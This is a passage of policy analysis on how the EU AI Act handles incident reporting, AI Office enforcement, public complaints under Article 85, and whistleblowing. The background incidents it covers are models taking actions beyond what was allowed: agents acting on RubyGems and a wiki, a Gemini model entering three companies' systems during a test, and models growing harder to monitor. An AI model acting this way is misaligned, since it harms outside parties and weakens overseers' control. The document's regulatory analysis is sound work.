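On 16 September, five days after the researchers published their findings on RubyGems, OpenAI announced an internal framework meant to speed up incident reporting. It also disclosed more cases of what it calls misalignment, in which models take actions that nobody intended. The framework could help with minor cases, which the law may not require companies to report but which can give early warning of worse ones. But OpenAI can change the framework, and following it does not necessarily mean the company has met its duties under Article 55.

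Other companies also disclosed incidents that autumn. Google announced on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic reported the visa applications to the US government, along with other unintended actions by its models. Soon afterwards a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process.

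Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies now decide how, when and what to report. This is somewhat too strong for the EU, where signatories have deadlines and a list of required contents, but companies there do first decide whether an event counts as a serious incident. GovAI adds that the EU rules do not require an independent external investigation. Outside investigators did examine some of the incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, but their inquiries were voluntary and limited in scope, and left important questions unanswered.

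Arnold and Llerena warn that a firm that volunteers information will face more scrutiny than a less cooperative one. A clear reporting duty that regulators enforce against silent companies would reduce this disadvantage.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August. It can demand information, evaluate a model and request measures to reduce risks. Soares reports that it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but Scannell told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep models off the European market. These accounts differ mostly because the Commission can request a withdrawal and fine a company that refuses, but has no technical means of removing a model that remains available online.

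Article 55 already applied at the time of the May and July incidents, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. A company that still had not filed a required report in September would find it harder to argue that its failure belonged to the period before the Commission had that power.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Before August, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. 黃 reports that the Commission announced a 38-person enforcement team on 31 July. Fortune (2026) described the team as part of the EU's "tech sovereignty" strategy. It is unclear how far the team overlaps with the 40 safety staff.

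Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but not enough political backing, resources or technical expertise. Uuk (2026) noted wider criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Staff shortages matter more when companies do not report incidents, because the Office then has to find them as well as assess them.

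### Requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in the week of 24 August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed this to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026). The requests on safety covered security, independent external testing and the monitoring of models in use. The security questions included whether companies ran models in environments that the models could not break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

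These requests went to companies whether or not they had reported an incident. By early September the Commission was also working on the incidents with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and had urged developers to take incident reporting seriously.

More specific questions followed in October. According to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the European Commission had demanded information from both companies. On the same day, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

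If the Commission sends a model provider a formal request, it can fine the provider for a misleading reply even if nobody can show that the original incident was reportable. A request therefore avoids part of the dispute over Article 3(49), although a company could still argue that the Act does not apply to its tests.

The Commission sent both companies a second set of questions in November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission may have wanted to check a figure it already had, but asking for the number of incidents four months after the Hugging Face breach suggests that the reports and briefings had not given it a complete count.

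Both companies had answered by 24 November. The next day Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed the two rounds of questions but declined to publish the number of incidents. The AI Office may now know of cases that have not been made public.

The companies under scrutiny still supply the answers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers declare. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has fixed a problem or replaced the model involved. Pandit said regulators should therefore concentrate on preventing the next incident, for example by restricting models' internet access until the company has solved the safety problem.

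On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not found either company in breach. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could investigate on that basis without deciding whether OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems or wiki incidents.

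## The public's right to complain, in force since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 85 has let anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. People can complain without the company's cooperation, so a complaint could alert the authority to harm that the company has missed or concealed. Its usefulness depends on what complainants can find out and what the authority must do when it receives a complaint.

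### How the right arose

The Commission's 2021 proposal gave people affected by AI systems no right to complain. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions, urged legislators to add rights and remedies for affected people. More than 100 civil society organisations made a similar demand that November.

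Under the Council's position of December 2022, anybody could complain, and the authority would handle the complaint under its own procedures. Parliament's text of June 2023 went further. It would have required the authority to tell complainants about progress and the outcome, and allowed them to go to court if they heard nothing for three months. But only individuals and groups of individuals could have complained, and only about AI systems relating to them.

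The final article largely follows the Council's version. The negotiators let more people complain but dropped the authority's duty to answer them. The official justification, in the European Commission's *Recital 170*, is that EU and national law already provide effective remedies to people whose rights are harmed by AI systems.

### What Article 85 requires

Under the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, any natural or legal person "having grounds to consider" that someone has infringed the Act may complain. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, complainants need no specific interest or legal standing, so a consumer group, a competitor or a journalist can complain about a system that has never affected them.

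A complaint must allege an infringement of the Act, not just harm. If a system meets every requirement and still contributes to a death, the provider may have to report the death under Article 73, but the family has no infringement to allege. The infringement need not have caused any harm. Once the high-risk rules apply, a nurse who sees untrained staff overseeing a high-risk system can complain before it hurts a patient, whereas providers do not have to report near misses.

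The standard for sufficient grounds is unsettled. The wording requires grounds for suspicion, not proof, though a strict authority might expect evidence that only the company has.

The authority must take complaints "into account" in its market surveillance and handle them under its own procedures. Under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, an authority weighs consumer complaints alongside other factors when deciding what to inspect. Article 85 sets no deadline and does not require the authority to investigate or reply.

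The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives complainants much stronger rights than the AI Act does. Article 77 requires the authority to tell them about the complaint's progress and outcome. Article 78 lets them challenge a binding decision in court, or sue if the authority ignores the complaint or gives them no update for three months. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a data protection complaint is more than a petition and that courts must be able to review the authority's decision in full.

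An AI authority could argue that the AI Act has no equivalent of Article 78 of the GDPR. A complainant could rely on the general right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but would probably have to show that the authority's inaction affected one of their own rights. The authority has the better case on the Act's wording, though national administrative law may still require it to reply.

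Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, a complaint about a hiring or credit system can hardly rely on them until December 2027. Complainants can already invoke the Act's transparency rules, such as the duty to label deepfakes, and its bans, which since 2 December 2026 have included AI that makes realistic sexual images of people without their consent.

### Where a complaint goes

National authorities handle complaints about most AI systems, but the AI Office handles those about chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on their maker's own model. The amended Article 75, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the Office solely responsible for the providers of these chatbots, even if different companies in the same group build the model and the chatbot. Exceptions to the Office's sole responsibility include AI in products such as lifts and medical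 devices, and systems for critical infrastructure and the courts. Under Article 75a, the Office may use its powers after an Article 85 complaint.

Organisations that only use such a system stay under national supervision, according to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Suppose an insurer uses ChatGPT to assess claims. A complaint about OpenAI goes to the AI Office, and one about the insurer goes to the national authority. If the insurer builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's model, the insurer is the provider and the national authority handles both kinds of complaint. A customer may have no way of knowing which arrangement applies.

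A national authority that suspects a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. The Office has no such deadline when a member of the public writes to it directly. Complainants may do better to ask their national authority to make the request, although the authority can decline.

The public has no right to complain about a general-purpose model itself. Article 89(2) gives that right only to downstream providers, who must describe the facts and the provisions they believe the model company has breached. They may know a lot about the model, but their own products depend on it, so they have a reason not to accuse the company.

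The operators of RubyGems or the German-language wiki could therefore have complained about OpenAI's models only if they also built products on them. They could have complained about OpenAI's agents as AI systems, but only if OpenAI had broken a rule for AI systems, and the duty to report incidents under Article 55 is a rule for models. Anyone can still write to the AI Office, which may act on what it learns.

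| Subject | Who may complain or report | Recipient | Right to an answer under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most AI systems | Anyone | National authority | None in Article 85 |
| A chatbot built on its maker's own general-purpose model | Anyone | AI Office | None in Article 85 |
| A general-purpose model | Downstream providers | AI Office | None in Article 89 |
| A breach of the Act discovered through work | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection | National whistleblowing authority | Feedback, normally within three months |
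| Unlawful use of personal data | The person whose data it is | Data protection authority | Progress and outcome, with a route to court |

### Insiders, scientific experts and confidentiality

Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former employees, against retaliation. They also have a firmer right to an answer than people injured by the system they report, because the national authority must normally acknowledge their report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

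The AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to an AI model provider can report anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without revealing their identity. Such reports could matter a great deal for incidents inside test environments, which outsiders often discover late or never.

The Commission's scientific panel may also send the Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission may then use its enforcement powers. Outside researchers cannot file an alert themselves, but they could give their evidence to a panel member.

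None of these routes lets a complainant see what the company has told the regulator. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and the conduct of inspections and investigations. An authority could probably still tell a complainant that it had opened a case, but the Act does not require it to.

The company under investigation has more access to the AI Office's file than the complainant does. Article 75d entitles the company to see the file on negotiated terms. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that draft rules from autumn 2026 would limit this access to the company's outside advisers. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the safeguards on file access but recommends stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission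 information. The AI Office must publish its decisions at the end of formal proceedings, but a complaint that never leads to proceedings may leave no public record.

### The family in Ghent

In the emergency-call example, the man's family must first discover that an AI system ranked his call. The Act requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when a system helps make decisions about them, although a dispatcher is unlikely to explain this to a man with chest pain. Public authorities must also register their use of most such systems in an EU database, where the family could look up the dispatch centre.

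Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in it. Here the affected person is dead, and the Act does not settle whether his relatives can use the right in his place. The GDPR is of little help because it does not cover the personal data of the dead. The family can complain under Article 85 without having to show standing, but that article does not entitle them to any information.

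Next, the family needs to identify an infringement. They could allege that the system was not accurate enough, that the centre had not trained its dispatchers to question the rankings, or that nobody reported the death. They would be partly guessing, because the evidence is in the system's logs. The centre has to keep those logs for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. If the family complains in October 2028, the centre may already have lawfully deleted the record of the 2 March call.

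The Belgian authority would handle the complaint because the Munich company built the system on a specialised model. If the company had used its own general-purpose model, the family would have had to complain to the AI Office about the company and to the Belgian authority about the centre.

A complaint is most useful if the centre never reviewed the call. Suppose the family complains on 15 May and the authority writes to the company on 22 May. The company then knows of the death and the suspected cause, so it has until 1 June to report under Article 73. After a death, a suspected link is enough to require a report, even if the company objects that the family's suspicion does not establish an incident. The family could start the time limit sooner by writing to the company themselves, since it depends on what the company knows, not on who told it.

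If the centre did review the call and the company reported it in March, the authority already has the facts when the complaint arrives. It can use the complaint to test the company's account, for example by asking the family what the caller's wife heard the dispatcher say. The authority does not have to tell the family that a report exists.

The family may learn more from a lawsuit. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software first sold after 9 December 2026, lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. This supports the argument in Recital 170 that other laws provide remedies. But a lawsuit is expensive, and it too requires the family to know that AI was involved.

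### National authorities and the first complaints

The European Commission describes individuals' complaints as "an essential contribution to an effective enforcement of the AI Act", but many countries were slow to say who would receive them. Member states had to name their authorities and a single contact point by 2 August 2025. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The decisions in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were still pending.

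By 17 June, nine countries had named both types of authority that the Act requires, according to the Future of Life Institute. Another 12 had taken some steps, and six had named none.

A Danish bill on supervision lapsed when the country held an election in March 2026, and in August the government had still not decided who would enforce the transparency rules. Johan Busse, who chairs the Danish Data Ethics Council, said in B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Danish industry also objected, because companies had to follow rules that no authority could advise them on.

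Germany published its implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), in the Bundesgesetzblatt on 28 July, shortly before the right to complain took effect. Section 8 makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as energy and telecoms, the central complaints office. If another market surveillance authority is responsible, the office forwards the complaint and tells the complainant where it has gone. This goes beyond Article 85 but falls well short of telling complainants what the authority decided.

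Complaints will probably be forwarded often, because the financial regulator supervises much of the AI that banks and insurers use, and the federal states supervise systems that their own public bodies use. If a German family were in the position of the one in Ghent, its complaint about the dispatch centre could go to a state authority while the Bundesnetzagentur kept the part about the provider. vzbv (2025), the federation of German consumer organisations, had asked for a simple complaints system and a single channel of communication that would stay open after a complaint was forwarded. Blinn (2026) repeated to the German parliament that the system must be easy to find and use.

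Other countries have also divided the work. Ireland named some 15 authorities in September 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives the total in its title. Specialised authorities know their industries, so a medical regulator can judge a diagnostic tool better than a telecoms regulator can. But people who cannot tell which law or industry is involved need a single place to send their complaints, and in mid-2026 many countries did not offer one.

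No complaint under Article 85 appears to have become public by early December 2026, and no authority appears to have announced an outcome. The right had then been in force for only four months, and most of the rules people might invoke did not yet apply. Authorities may also have received complaints without announcing them.

### Whether regulators should take incident reports from the public

A complaint under Article 85 must allege a breach of the law. A regulator could also accept simple incident reports from people who know that something went wrong but not whether anybody broke a rule. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, healthcare and nuclear power, for lessons for AI regulators. Wei and Heim favour collecting reports from many kinds of people when knowledge of incidents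 is spread among them.

Evidence from other fields suggests that additional groups find incidents that the main reporters miss. In one hospital emergency department, staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers found others. In US aviation, air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports in a database of wildlife collisions and added details to another 7% that others had already submitted. Pesticide regulators rely on farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres, partly because the harm often happens far from the manufacturer.

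Most of these examples involve people who can recognise what they have seen. An air traffic controller knows that a plane has hit a bird, but a rejected job applicant may not know that an AI system read the application. The evidence is therefore stronger for taking reports from dispatchers, doctors and recruiters than from the general public. The hospital study best supports including families, though they could see that the hospital was treating the patient.

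Public reports also reach regulators without passing through the company, which is a considerable advantage when a company interprets its reporting duty narrowly. Outside researchers, for example, brought the RubyGems case to light. A report can be useful even if it gets the cause wrong, as outsiders without the company's logs may often do. Even a vague report can prompt the AI Office to secure evidence, because it can order a company to explain how a system under its supervision works and to keep the relevant data.

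The volume of complaints is a more serious problem. Popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, and many would report rude or wrong answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of the EU's AI evaluation unit at 36. In 2024, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights found that complaints took up so much of data protection authorities' time that many authorities struggled to run their own investigations.

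Supporters of public reporting can answer that the GDPR obliges authorities to deal with each complaint, but an incident channel need not impose that duty. A regulator could sort reports by severity, group similar ones and investigate only the patterns, such as a run of refused loans. Sceptics can reasonably reply that the number of reports also depends on publicity, since a news story about a chatbot could prompt thousands in a day, while a biased system that nobody knows about prompts none.

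Poor quality and cost are easier to manage. A form can ask for the date, the product and a copy of the output, and staff can compare the answers with the company's own reports. Staff still have to read the complaints, and a country that has not named an authority cannot start. Existing public databases are a cheaper source of information, but Wei and Heim find that they often lack the details needed to learn from an incident, and that companies and governments have not committed to them.

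The two main objections apply to different products. The public can see a good deal of what chatbots do, and the regulator's difficulty is the number of reports. Hidden systems that rank calls or applications would draw few reports because people do not know about them, and telling people would help more than a new form. Consumer organisations could do some of the sorting in both cases, since Article 85 already lets them collect individual accounts and submit one well-argued complaint.

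Wei and Heim also warn that a single reporting system rarely serves both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. EU market surveillance authorities can penalise the companies that report to them, so a provider or a hospital has a reason to say as little as the law allows. An injured patient or a rejected applicant can complain without fearing a fine.
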